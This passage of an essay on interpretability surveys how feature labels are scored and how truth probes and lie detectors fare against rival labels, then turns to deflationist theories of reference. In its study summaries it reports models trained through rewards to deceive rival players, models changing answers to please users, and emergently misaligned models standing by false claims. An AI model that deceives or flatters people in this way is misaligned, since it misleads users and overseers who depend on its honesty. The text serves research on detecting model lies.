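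Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scores by damaging correct labels. They made a label too narrow by randomly removing half of the inputs it covered, or too broad by adding inputs it should not cover. A reliable score should fall in both cases, but only five consistently did, including overlap and ordinary correlation.

Scores also failed to separate rival labels when researchers tested the labels only on the most activating inputs plus a random sample. Suppose a feature responds to texts about pets, and 3 in 1,000 of the remaining texts are about other animals. A random sample of 100 of these remaining texts contains 0.3 texts about other animals on average, so the label "animal" will usually produce no errors. To separate it from "pet", researchers have to deliberately include texts about other animals, such as bears and flamingos.

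Even a good score depends on which inputs are tested. Of the four labels in the table, only "pet" has a perfect overlap score, but "dog or cat" would also have one on these six pictures. Distinguishing the two labels would require a picture of a different pet, such as a goldfish.

### How much scores vary

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a feature's score depends on the scoring procedure. They used sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, with about 250 active features per experiment. They varied the corpus, the random sample of activating texts, the model that wrote the label, and the label's wording. For each change they computed an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is near 1 if each feature keeps its score, and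 near 0 if the scores look randomly reassigned among features. Each cell gives the Pythia value, then the Apertus value.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Sample of activating texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

The last two rows compare the scores of different labels for the same feature. Rewording a label makes little difference under either test, as one would hope. Under detection, it also matters fairly little which model wrote the label. That would be reassuring if the two models' labels always had the same meaning. Automatic measures did rate the labels as similar, but these ratings stayed high even where scores varied a lot, so the measures are probably too coarse to distinguish labels like "dog" and "pet".

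The second row is a bigger problem for using scores to choose between rival labels. When a new set of activating texts is drawn at random, a feature's old score barely predicts its new one, so two labels that differ by a few points could easily change places. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only whether scores are consistent, not whether they measure the right thing, but inconsistent scores can hardly do so.

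Labels are often far from exact, which leaves room for rivals. Paulo and Belrose scored labels for their 32,768-element dictionaries by detection, using 100 activating and 100 other texts for each element. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5, and only a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8. *DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failed labels, looks for rivals directly by comparing three independently generated descriptions for each of 16,384 features. It groups phrases with similar meanings and treats a phrase that only one describer used as a sign of disagreement.

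One label may also fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines this in 722 human-labelled features. Detection scoring does not penalise such a label, because it compares a feature's activating texts with unrelated texts, not with texts that activate a similar feature. The paper therefore proposes scoring a label by how well it distinguishes a feature from its near neighbours, although the score would depend on the choice of neighbours.

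### One neuron, several corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a label can depend on which texts researchers use. They collected the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, separately for several datasets, including Wikipedia articles and books. A neuron's top sentences could share one obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. They attributed this illusion partly to each dataset containing only a narrow slice of the sentences possible in English.

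Neither theme seems to be the neuron's concept. But a label covering both would be a disjunction such as "song titles or dates", and a third dataset might add another item.

The figures for changes of corpus in the table above suggest that the problem persists. A drop in score on a new corpus does not always indicate a problem, since a feature for legal citations would rarely activate on computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore also compared the Pile and C4, two broad collections that consist largely of web text. Scores were unstable there too, which specialised features can hardly explain.

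*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes a more careful choice of inputs for models of computer code. It holds that a reading of a neuron must specify both a set of inputs and a rule for turning the activations into a statement. To test whether a neuron stands for a loop, for example, a researcher needs code with loops and also text where the word "for" has another role, such as in a comment. The researcher then varies the names and numbers in the code at the rates at which they occur in real programs, and measures the neuron's ordinary behaviour on other code. Researchers who write their own templates rarely include the word in another role, and those who sample from a corpus don't control for it, so either way "loop" and "the word 'for'" remain rival labels.

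### Decoding activations into sentences

Newer methods turn activations directly into sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the question contains placeholder tokens, and researchers insert the other model's activations at those positions. During training, the oracle answers questions with known answers, such as which words came next or what instructions the other model had received. In the tests, it must report information that the input text does not contain.

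An oracle produces fluent English whether or not it has extracted anything from the activations. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, report that existing decoders give incomplete or invented descriptions. A decoder's answer may also reflect its own knowledge instead of that of the model it is decoding, a possibility that *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to detect particular concepts that may be present in the activations.

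Researchers check decoders mostly on cases where they know the answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used models fine-tuned to hold a secret word without writing it. They compared five ways to estimate how much confidence an oracle's answer deserves, with 6,000 samples per method for each of four oracles. The best approach was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one. When the oracle had to write its answer freely, agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal.

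Zhao and colleagues instead reconstruct the text that produced the activations, and a separate model answers questions about the reconstruction. The method is easier to check because people can read the reconstructed text. It also outperformed the strongest alternative at recovering the gist of texts, by up to 17.1 percentage points.

These checks help catch made-up content, but they do little to decide between rival labels. A reconstructed sentence is the same whether a direction in the activations stands for "true" or for "widely believed". An oracle that scores candidate labels cannot choose one that nobody listed. The secret-word test has a right answer because someone deliberately put the word there, but nobody chose the content of a feature that emerged in ordinary training.

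### A direction for truth

The best-studied rival labels concern truth. A probe can often separate a language model's activations on true statements from its activations on false ones, and many researchers hope to use such probes to detect when a model is lying. Whether this works depends on which label is right, because a direction that represents "what people usually say" would be of little use for catching popular falsehoods.

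Burns and colleagues (2023) found a direction that separates true statements from false ones without telling the probe which were true. Because a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, they trained the probe to give the two confident and opposite answers. Marks and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear probes to simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and found that the probes carried over to other topics and sentence structures. But Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features also meet Burns and colleagues' condition. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, the method could find a direction that tracked the added word instead of truth.

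Several other concepts fit the usual training data as well as "true" does. The table gives four labels and some statements that fit some of the labels but not others.

| Statement and setting | True | Widely believed today | Likely to appear here | The speaker would call it true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", in an encyclopedia | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "People use only ten per cent of their brains", in a self-help book | no | yes | yes | yes |
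| "The Sun goes round the Earth", from a medieval astronomer | no | no | yes | yes |
| "7 × 6 = 13", from a pupil told to answer wrongly | no | no | yes | no |

Any two labels differ in at least one row, so the choice between them is at worst underdetermined. But researchers have usually trained truth probes on statements like the first and on plain falsehoods such as "Paris is in Japan", and all four labels match on both kinds of statement.

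*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that these concepts are also hard to separate in ordinary text, and describes a toy world in which a model has a reason to separate them. Each training sequence makes two factual claims. In most sequences both are correct, but in a few both are random. A model that uses the first claim to infer whether the sequence is reliable can better predict the second, so training rewards an internal true-or-false signal. But the signal helps because the first claim's accuracy predicts the second's, so "this source is reliable" describes it at least as well as "this statement is true".

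### Truth against form and likelihood

The simplest rival to the label "truth" is a regularity in the sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences saying that a city is in a particular country, then tested it on sentences saying that a city is not in a particular country. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 if every true statement scores higher than every false one, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 if the ranking is fully reversed.

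From layer 4, the probe was almost perfect on sentences without negation. But from layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated sentences was about 0, so it consistently ranked false statements above true ones. This is what we would expect if the direction represented "the city and the country belong together", since "Paris is not in France" scores high on that concept but is false, while "Paris is not in Australia" scores low but is true. In the middle layers the probe handled negation well, so the test with negated sentences supports different labels at different depths.

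Likelihood is harder to exclude as a label because it accompanies truth in so much text. Marks and Tegmark used a control dataset of likely and unlikely text continuations, with no factual claims. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes probes trained on this dataset and then tested on true and false statements. Probes built from the paper's proposed summary of the network's computation transferred to truth better than probes built from activations. The paper presents this as evidence for its summary, but it also means that a direction can do well as a truth probe without being fitted to truth.

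### Truth against the answer the task calls for

Suppose a system prompt states that a secret flag is 1, and the model should report 1 to an ally and 0 to a rival. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used this game to compare two labels, "the true value" and "the answer the task prescribes". The labels agree on every ally trial and disagree on every rival trial, so fitting a probe on ally trials alone gives the same probe under either label. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

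The probe's AUROC on rival trials under one label is therefore 1 minus its AUROC under the other. In a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC on rival trials of 0.006 for truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the 0.006 is not evidence that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

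The second probe is a different direction, so it does not change the label of the first. Jayabahu also cautions that the second probe had about twice as much training data and may only read a copy of the flag, since the prompt states the value. The first direction still has two candidate labels, "the answer the task prescribes" and "the answer the model is about to give", which also coincide almost always because the model made almost no mistakes in the game.

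Ally-fitted probes vary in whether they track the truth on rival trials. In two models that gave every rival the same answer regardless of the flag, ally-fitted probes still tracked the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, Jayabahu fitted two probes for Llama 3.1 8B under different system prompts. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials from one of those prompts, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

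The same ambiguity affects probes that researchers have proposed as lie detectors. To test them, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets in which truth runs against a rival:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains earlier questions with wrong answers, because a stated scoring rule rewards them. A wrong answer is then the more likely one.
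- **Persona's belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets, the wrong one in square brackets.

The table gives the AUROC for truth on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the rival label describes the probe better than "true" does.

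| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own mixture | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

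All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 for truth on the compliance dataset, and the exception gave mostly inverted scores elsewhere. Every true answer in that dataset breaks the instruction, so the first probe's 0.105 for truth is equivalent to 0.895 for compliance. But the four earlier probes in the table scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on an easier test, where honest answers came from the default assistant and false ones from characters such as a flat-earther.

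Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple statements and on questions the model was told to answer incorrectly. Its perfect scores are unsurprising, as they acknowledge, because they chose the training data to rule out these rival labels. It also did best when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, with an AUROC of 0.976, which is more informative. But a probe can pass the tests for three rival labels and still track a fourth. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three datasets but scored only 0.171 when the answers shared a character's prompt.

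Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: truths by definition, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when a model changed its answer to please a user who claimed expertise. They did about as badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

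One probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have many truth directions, from very general to very specific. When they steered the model, the specific directions raised its confidence in correct answers, while the general one made performance slightly worse. So the general direction fits the label "true" best when judged by what activates it but poorly when judged by steering, and people using these two tests could reasonably disagree about its label.

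### Truth against the speaker's view

Role-play separates truth from what the speaker would call true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Because both groups are false, any difference in their probe scores must come from something other than truth.

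Under every kind of role-play, the probe's scores fell less for falsehoods that the character would have accepted than for other falsehoods. But role-play did not make the accepted falsehoods look true. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play a character raised their average score by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86.

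If both figures are on the same scale, the accepted falsehoods already scored about 0.38 before the fine-tuning, well above an average falsehood. Perhaps the probe responds partly to how often people have asserted a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear.

The results were different for a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. The probe's scores for falsehoods denying or praising historical atrocities rose by 0.28. In tests across a wider range of topics, the model stood by false claims under challenge 56% of the time and drew on them in later reasoning 82% of the time. A speaker's view that affects both the probe and the model's reasoning is a stronger rival to "true" than a role the model plays. However, the training had also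 rotated the truth direction considerably (the cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58), so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe for each model. They were therefore comparing two different directions and assuming that the same label fitted both.

Two features of Sturgeon and colleagues' method may reconcile these results with the failures of many probes in von Klinski and colleagues' role-play tests. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain true and false statements, and the chat-format probe of this kind was among the few that remained stable in the role-play tests. They also placed the statements in the user's turn, whereas von Klinski and colleagues tested the model's own answers. A probe that detects the speaker's view might give different results in the two positions because the speaker is different.

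Another candidate label is the model's own commitment to an answer. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers fitted a probe to a model's first answer and kept it fixed while the user replied and the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's score moved with whichever answer the model kept. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise only to a limited extent to a model's own answers, which contain real mistakes. It suggests that the probes read the model's own judgement of what is true, which fits the finding that their scores predicted whether the model would later retract an answer.

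### Rivals that more data may not separate

Researchers could test the earlier rival labels by writing inputs on which the two disagree and checking which one the direction follows. This works less well for "true" and "what the model itself takes to be true". Von Klinski and colleagues defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, and they discarded every question on which the assistant was wrong, so the two labels agree throughout their data. Keeping the model's mistakes would separate the labels, but if a probe then scored a mistaken answer as true, one could still say either that the direction stands for the model's own view or that it stands for truth and the model is wrong about this case. The same choice arose with the plush toy that activated the dog feature, and more mistaken answers would not settle which reading is right.

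"True" and "what well-informed people accept" are also hard to separate in practice, because people supply the labels. A test would need statements that well-informed people get wrong, and nobody can knowingly write those down. One could store a model now and wait for science to overturn some accepted claims, but the cases would be few, and the model's training text would mostly support the mistaken view. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly objects that probes may reflect the choices of the people who labelled the data instead of what the model represents. It also objects to sorting every statement into true and false, because a model may have too little information to support either. A probe trained on two categories must still put such statements into one of them.

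Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to know which proposition it represents or what attitude it takes to that proposition. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and it may hold either as a belief, a goal or a supposition. Likewise, if the truth direction is active while a model processes "The Earth is flat", the model may believe the statement or be supposing it for the sake of argument. Beliefs and suppositions lead to different behaviour, so further data can help distinguish them, though the relevant evidence comes more from the model's later reasoning and actions than from the inputs that activate the direction.

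Finally, some rival labels apply to exactly the same possible inputs, as "equal-sided" and "equal-angled" do for triangles. "True" and "has a false negation" are such a pair, because a statement is true exactly when its negation is false. Researchers could intervene on the network to find out whether it represents a statement's negation when it computes the direction, but whether the result bears on what the direction means depends on what determines meaning.

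## Deflationary theories of reference

Asking what determines the meaning of a direction assumes that something does, and that a theory could identify it. Deflationists about reference reject this assumption. They think that sentences such as "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" cover all there is to say about reference, so nobody should expect to discover an underlying relation between words and things. This makes the indeterminacy that Quine and Putnam described look harmless for the words one speaks. The view is less reassuring about features, because nobody uses them as words.

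### The disquotational schema

Deflationism about reference follows the pattern of deflationism about truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), deflationists hold that the instances of one schema capture everything significant about truth:

"*p*" is true if and only if *p*.

For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Calling the sentence true has the same effect as removing its quotation marks and asserting it, so philosophers call the schema disquotational. Campa (2020), in *Deflationism about Reference*, gives the counterpart for names:

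For every *x*, "*a*" refers to *x* if and only if *x* = *a*.

For a general term like "rabbit", the schema becomes: "rabbit" refers to *x* if and only if *x* is a rabbit.

Inflationists also accept these sentences, but want to know why the sentences hold. Deflationists think there is no general answer. All mammals are mammals because of their common descent, but no such shared explanation makes both chess and catch games. Deflationists think truth is more like being a game. On this view, "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" is true because of Venezuela's political history, "The earth revolves around the sun" is true because of the physics of the solar system, and nothing further makes both of them true.

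The word "refers" is still useful because it lets people generalise. Suppose a list of names is in a sealed envelope. Someone who says "Everyone the list refers to is a philosopher" is claiming that if "Kant" is on the list then Kant is a philosopher, that if "Hume" is on the list then Hume is a philosopher, and so on for every name. Once the envelope is open, one can name the people directly without using the word "refers".

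### Horwich and Field

The philosophers Paul Horwich and Hartry Field developed the two best-known versions of the view. Horwich starts from propositions and their constituents, which different languages can share. The English "rabbit" and the French "lapin" express the same constituent, which refers to rabbits, and each word refers to whatever its constituent refers to. A separate theory of meaning explains why a word expresses one constituent and not another. In *Truth* (1998), Horwich holds that his account of truth requires a use theory of meaning, on which a word gets its meaning from how people use it.

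Field's "Deflationist Views of Meaning and Content" (1994) starts from sentences as a particular speaker understands them. For that speaker, "'Snow is white' is true" has the same cognitive content as "Snow is white". This equivalence therefore covers only language that the speaker understands, and the speaker must first translate a foreign word into their own language. Campa extends Field's approach from truth to reference and stresses that, on this approach, translations are more or less suitable to a context, with no sharp line between correct and incorrect ones.

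The schema does not cover the link between a word and the constituent it expresses in Horwich's version, or the quality of a translation in Field's. This gap is easy to overlook when the words are one's own.

### Why one's own words seem safe

Suppose someone asks whether the English word "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, the alternative from Quine's "gavagai" example. By the schema, "rabbit" refers to a thing only if that thing is a rabbit. An ear still attached to a rabbit is not a rabbit, so "rabbit" does not refer to it. The same reasoning shows that "cat" does not refer to cherries. These answers use the words whose reference is in question, but a deflationist can accept this because she is not trying to explain how the words got their reference.

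Nimtz (2005) agrees that reference could hardly be indeterminate if the trivial instances of the disquotational schema were all the facts about it, but adds that disquotational theories avoid the problem of indeterminacy without solving it. Campa distinguishes the question of what reference is, which the schema answers, from the question of how a word comes to be connected with some part of the world, which it does not answer. Kilimanjaro plus one atom and Kilimanjaro minus one atom are equally good candidates for the referent of "Kilimanjaro", and people's use of the name does not determine which one it refers to. Yet it remains trivially true that "Kilimanjaro" refers to Kilimanjaro. Campa concludes that deflationism is compatible with indeterminacy, which arises only in the answer to the second question.

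Field found a case of indeterminacy in the language of mathematics. The symbol "*i*" stands for one of the two square roots of −1, but exchanging the roots throughout algebra would leave every truth intact. Suppose someone introduces "*t*" as another name for one of the roots. A person who thought there was a hidden answer to whether *i* equals *t* or −*t* might give each option a probability of one half. According to Campa, Field proposes that a person who regards the matter as indeterminate has degrees of belief in the two options that add up to less than 1, although she is certain that one or the other holds. This account describes indeterminacy as an attitude to sentences and needs no theory of reference.

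The proposal also lets a deflationist distinguish underdetermination from indeterminacy in features. A researcher who is unsure whether a feature means "dog" or "member of the dog family" should divide her confidence between them and test the feature on a picture of a wolf. If she regards the choice between "dog" and "undetached dog parts" as indeterminate, she should have little confidence in either, and no picture would change that. Campa objects that Field's account works only when people notice the indeterminacy, as they do with "*i*" but not with "Kilimanjaro". Someone who is happy with the label "dog" would not notice it either.

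### Why features need translating

The comfort that deflationists offer about one's own words does not extend to features, for the following reasons.

1. The schema gives the reference of an expression only to someone who already understands the expression.
2. Nobody understands a feature in this way.
3. So, for a deflationist, a feature refers to something only by way of a translation into words that someone understands.
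4. There are many translations, because concept mappings are cheap.
5. So nothing in the theory gives a feature one referent over another.

The first premise is true of Field's version by design. Horwich's schema applies to constituents whether or not anyone has a word for them, but this is of limited help. Campa reports an objection by Button that nobody can write down all the instances of the schema, because there are more constituents than expressions. Most real numbers, for example, have no name. A network may likewise have features that no human language has a word for, which would leave nothing to put on the right-hand side. Context is also a problem, even for familiar words, since "I" refers to a different person depending on who says it. *Disquotation, Translation, and Context-Dependence* argues that this is a problem of principle that appeals to translation cannot solve.

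For the second premise, suppose researchers call a feature F17. "'F17' refers to F17" is true, but it only links the researchers' name to the feature, which is the vehicle and not the content. A researcher might instead try to learn F17 directly, as a child learns a first language, by watching it for a year and coining the word "blick" for whatever it responds to. "Blick" would then refer to blicks, but it would be her word, and she could still ask whether it matches F17 on inputs she has not yet seen. Tools that turn activations into English sentences have the same limitation, because disquoting a sentence does not show whether it translates the activations.

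The fourth premise is too strong. Most mappings that are easy to construct, such as the probe fitted to 1,001 coin tosses, are poor translations by any sensible standard. The argument needs several good translations of a feature, and many features have them, though far fewer than there are easy mappings.

In one respect, a feature's meaning is harder to settle than a foreign word's. Translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part" makes it clumsy to translate other expressions, such as the one for "same", which is a practical reason to avoid it. A feature that simply activates when a dog is present may not be connected to anything in the network that functions like "same" or "two". If it isn't, "dog", "undetached dog part" and "there is some dog here" fit equally well without adjusting any other interpretation, and labelling the feature with an English noun suggests more precision than it has.

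Deflationism makes reference trivial for words, but the choice of translation for a feature is still indeterminate, so the conclusion holds in a weaker form.

### The deflationist's replies

A deflationist can accept all this and deny that it is a problem. On this view, F17 refers to dogs relative to one translation and to dog parts relative to another, and it makes no sense to ask which it refers to apart from any translation. The choice between translations is practical. Someone who sorts photographs will prefer "dog" because it is short and familiar. She misses no fact about F17 by choosing it, because the inputs that activate F17 and the effects of disabling it are the same under either translation.

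These replies work well for rival mappings that agree on every input. A deflationist does not need them for rivals that disagree on some inputs, such as "dog" and "member of the dog family", because a deflationist, like anyone else, can say that a translation with false predictions is worse.

Making reference relative to a translation also departs from the way people talk, since researchers who say that a feature represents dogs do not usually add "on my translation". *Are truth and reference quasi-disquotational?* (2003) argues that Field's combination of disquotation and good translation fails as an analysis of the ordinary concept of reference. Field can instead propose the combination as a replacement for that concept, and researchers might not object.

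The claim that no fact is lost is more controversial, since it assumes that reference explains nothing. Moore (2022), in *Metasemantics, Moderate Inflationism, and Correspondence Truth*, distinguishes two disagreements between inflationists and deflationists, one about the order in which to explain semantic phenomena and the other about whether reference reduces to something more basic, such as causation. Moore defends a middle view on which reference explains other things, but no single relation underlies every case of it. On such a view, the relation that connects an image network's feature to dogs could differ from the one that connects a language model's feature to them.

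### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan's deflationism concerns representation inside brains and computers. It is independent of Horwich's and Field's views, because one could accept the disquotational schema for English words and still think that neural states really represent things, or the other way round. According to Egan, the scientific theory proper describes a system's mechanism and the mathematical function it computes, without mentioning content. Content belongs to a gloss, an informal commentary that connects this description to the capacity scientists want to explain.

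For feature F17, the theory proper would give its input weights, its activation threshold, and its effects on later layers. "Dog detector" would be a gloss, and so would any rival label. Two rival labels could both be acceptable if they served different purposes, but some labels could still be better than others. "Cat detector", for example, would not help anyone understand how the network sorts pictures of dogs.

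In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond summarises a dilemma that critics have raised for Egan's deflationary view. If being a representation is a trivial status that scientists confer for convenience, the view seems no different from denying that brains contain representations. If the status is substantial, an ordinary theory of representation could include whatever Egan says about it.

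### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) treats interpretations as more objective than a gloss. He proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Dennett was concerned with beliefs, which he took to be patterns in behaviour, but the same standard can apply to a learned feature.

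Suppose researchers record whether F17 is active on each of 1,000 pictures. A complete list takes 1,000 bits, one for each picture. They could instead write "active on dogs" and list the exceptions. Identifying each exception takes about 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, so a label with 20 exceptions needs about 200 bits plus a few words. The label captures a real pattern because it makes the description shorter, which isn't possible for a random division of the pictures. The probe that reproduces 1,001 coin tosses captures no such pattern, because describing its 1,000 weights and threshold takes at least as much space as listing the tosses.

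Suppose that "pet" also has 20 exceptions, but different ones. Both labels then describe real patterns in the same record. Dennett accepted that two interpretations of a person could differ substantially, and even lead to different predictions, with no deeper fact making one of them the true account of the person's beliefs. Neither label fits perfectly, and each leaves different firings as noise, so his view allows indeterminacy where the test of the 16 pictures would show only underdetermination. A third, more complicated label might fit better than both, but it would take longer to state, and Dennett left the balance between simplicity and accuracy to the interpreter.

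### Does content explain anything?

Researchers use feature labels to make predictions. Someone who labels F17 "dog" expects it to be active on a greyhound the network has never seen, and expects the network to become worse at telling spaniels from cats if F17 is disabled. If such predictions succeed, the feature's content seems to help explain what the network does. Field himself thought the most serious worry about deflationism was whether it could make sense of the explanatory role of truth conditions.

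The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with Mary, who wants to go to a party and believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue. If her belief is true, she will probably get there, so its truth seems to explain her success. A deflationist can explain her success without mentioning truth. She gets there because the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue and she believes that it is. On this view, the general claim that people with true beliefs tend to get what they want is shorthand for a long list of such cases, one for each belief.

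The same answer covers the prediction that F17 will be active when a picture shows a greyhound. The prediction follows from two claims, that F17 is active when a picture shows a dog and that a greyhound is a dog. Both use the word "dog", and neither uses "refers" or "represents". So the label supports predictions, but only as a hypothesis about which inputs activate the feature.

The answer is less complete for general claims about networks, such as "A classifier tends to be right when its features are accurate". Mary's belief is already in words the explainer understands, but F17 has to be translated first. If F17 is translated as "dog", the claim covers cases where F17 is active, there is a dog, and the network answers "dog". If F17 is given the permuted translation "cat", it would usually be inaccurate when the network was right. So the general claim holds under some translations and fails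 under others. An inflationist will say that the successful translations match a relation that F17 really has to dogs. The deflationist can reply that F17's causal connections to dogs explain why the translation succeeds, and that calling one of these connections "reference" adds nothing. This reply seems adequate as long as the successful translations differ only in the way that "dog" and "undetached dog part" do.

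Mistakes are harder for deflationists to account for. *Against Disquotation* argues that the deflationary strategy fails when psychologists explain unsuccessful behaviour by citing a false belief. The same issue arises for the classifier, discussed earlier, that labelled snowy fields as wolves. It may have a feature for wolves that is wrongly active on snow, or a feature for snow that is correctly active but that later layers wrongly treat as evidence of a wolf. The first explanation suggests changing what activates the feature, and the second suggests changing what the later layers do with it. Either repair might work. A deflationist would say that the two explanations differ only in translation, so there is no further question about which mistake the network made. Anyone who thinks there is such a question needs a theory of content that can answer it.

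### What a theory of representation is for

Richmond thinks that philosophers have tried to settle what neural representation is before asking what the notion does for science. He argues that it lets scientists use one domain as a model of another. Someone who found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it worked would probably describe some of its circuits as adding numbers, although they contain only electrical currents. Arithmetic would then give her a model of the machine's causal structure. Researchers do something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculations. When they disagree about which function best describes one of its moving parts, they discuss which astronomical relationship the part represents.

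This gives a practical way to choose between rival labels. Neuroscientists have debated whether a brain area that responds to faces represents only faces or some broader category. On Richmond's account, this is a debate about which tasks the area contributes to and which operations it uses. If the area also helps people recognise other things, a model based on faces alone will miss part of what it does. Similarly, place cells, which are active when an animal is in a particular location, also correlate with the direction it intends to turn, but only because animals move to one side when they prepare to turn. Location therefore gives the better model. Tests that separate "true" from "the answer the task calls for" work the same way.

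Whether a response counts as a mistake also becomes a modelling choice. If a feature for dogs responds to a plush toy and the deviation is uninteresting, a researcher can treat it as an error and leave it out of the model. If the response shows how the network uses outlines, she should include it, and it matters little whether she calls it an error.

On this account, the prediction about the greyhound comes from a causal model, and the label helps a researcher find and state that model. Richmond is a realist about the causal structure that such models describe, and he does not deny that a relation of representation exists. He compares "representation" to "tree", a word that ecologists use in true explanations without agreeing on what a tree is. Because he offers no definition of representation, the dilemma for Egan does not apply to him.

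Richmond warns against turning his account into a definition of representation. If the hippocampus, a brain region, represented everything that could model it well, then everyone's hippocampus would represent everyone else's. So a label cannot be a feature's content just because it is useful for modelling the feature. His account shows that interpretability research can make progress without a theory of content, but not whether features have determinate contents. Richmond would say that neuroscientists do not need to know this, which is persuasive for neuroscience but will not satisfy someone who wants to know for its own sake what a network represents.

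### The truth direction for a deflationist

A deflationist can read "This direction represents truth" as shorthand for a long list of claims. The direction is active on "Paris is in France" if and only if Paris is in France, active on "Paris is in Japan" if and only if Paris is in Japan, and so on for every statement the model can process. When a probe follows the answer the task calls for rather than the truth, many of these claims are false, so "true" is still a bad translation.

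Deflationism makes one explanation of truth directions less attractive. On that explanation, the network learned to detect an underlying nature that true statements share, as mammals do. According to deflationists, true statements share no such nature, so something else must unite the statements that activate the direction. Perhaps the model accepts them, or perhaps they resemble text from reliable sources. This is a reason to take the rival label "what the model itself takes to be true" seriously.

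Field's account also helps explain why "accepted" is so hard to separate from "true" as a translation of the direction. Calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it, so a speaker will call true exactly the sentences she accepts. The two words differ only in more complicated thoughts, such as "I accept this, but it might not be true". If the direction had a role in such thoughts, a deflationist would have a good reason to translate it as "true". If it is merely active whenever the model accepts a statement, both translations are equally good, and a deflationist will not look for a further fact to decide between them.

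Even on a deflationary view, "true" and "what well-informed people accept" differ in meaning. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. If the direction represents truth, it should be active on "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" if and only if the number is even, whatever anyone accepts. Researchers could record the direction's activity on this sentence, but they could not check whether it was correct. Since the model learned from text by people who did not know either, any match between the activity and the facts would be a coincidence. A deflationist can therefore accept this difference in meaning and still doubt that any direction in such a model tracks truths that people don't know.

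## Causal theories of reference

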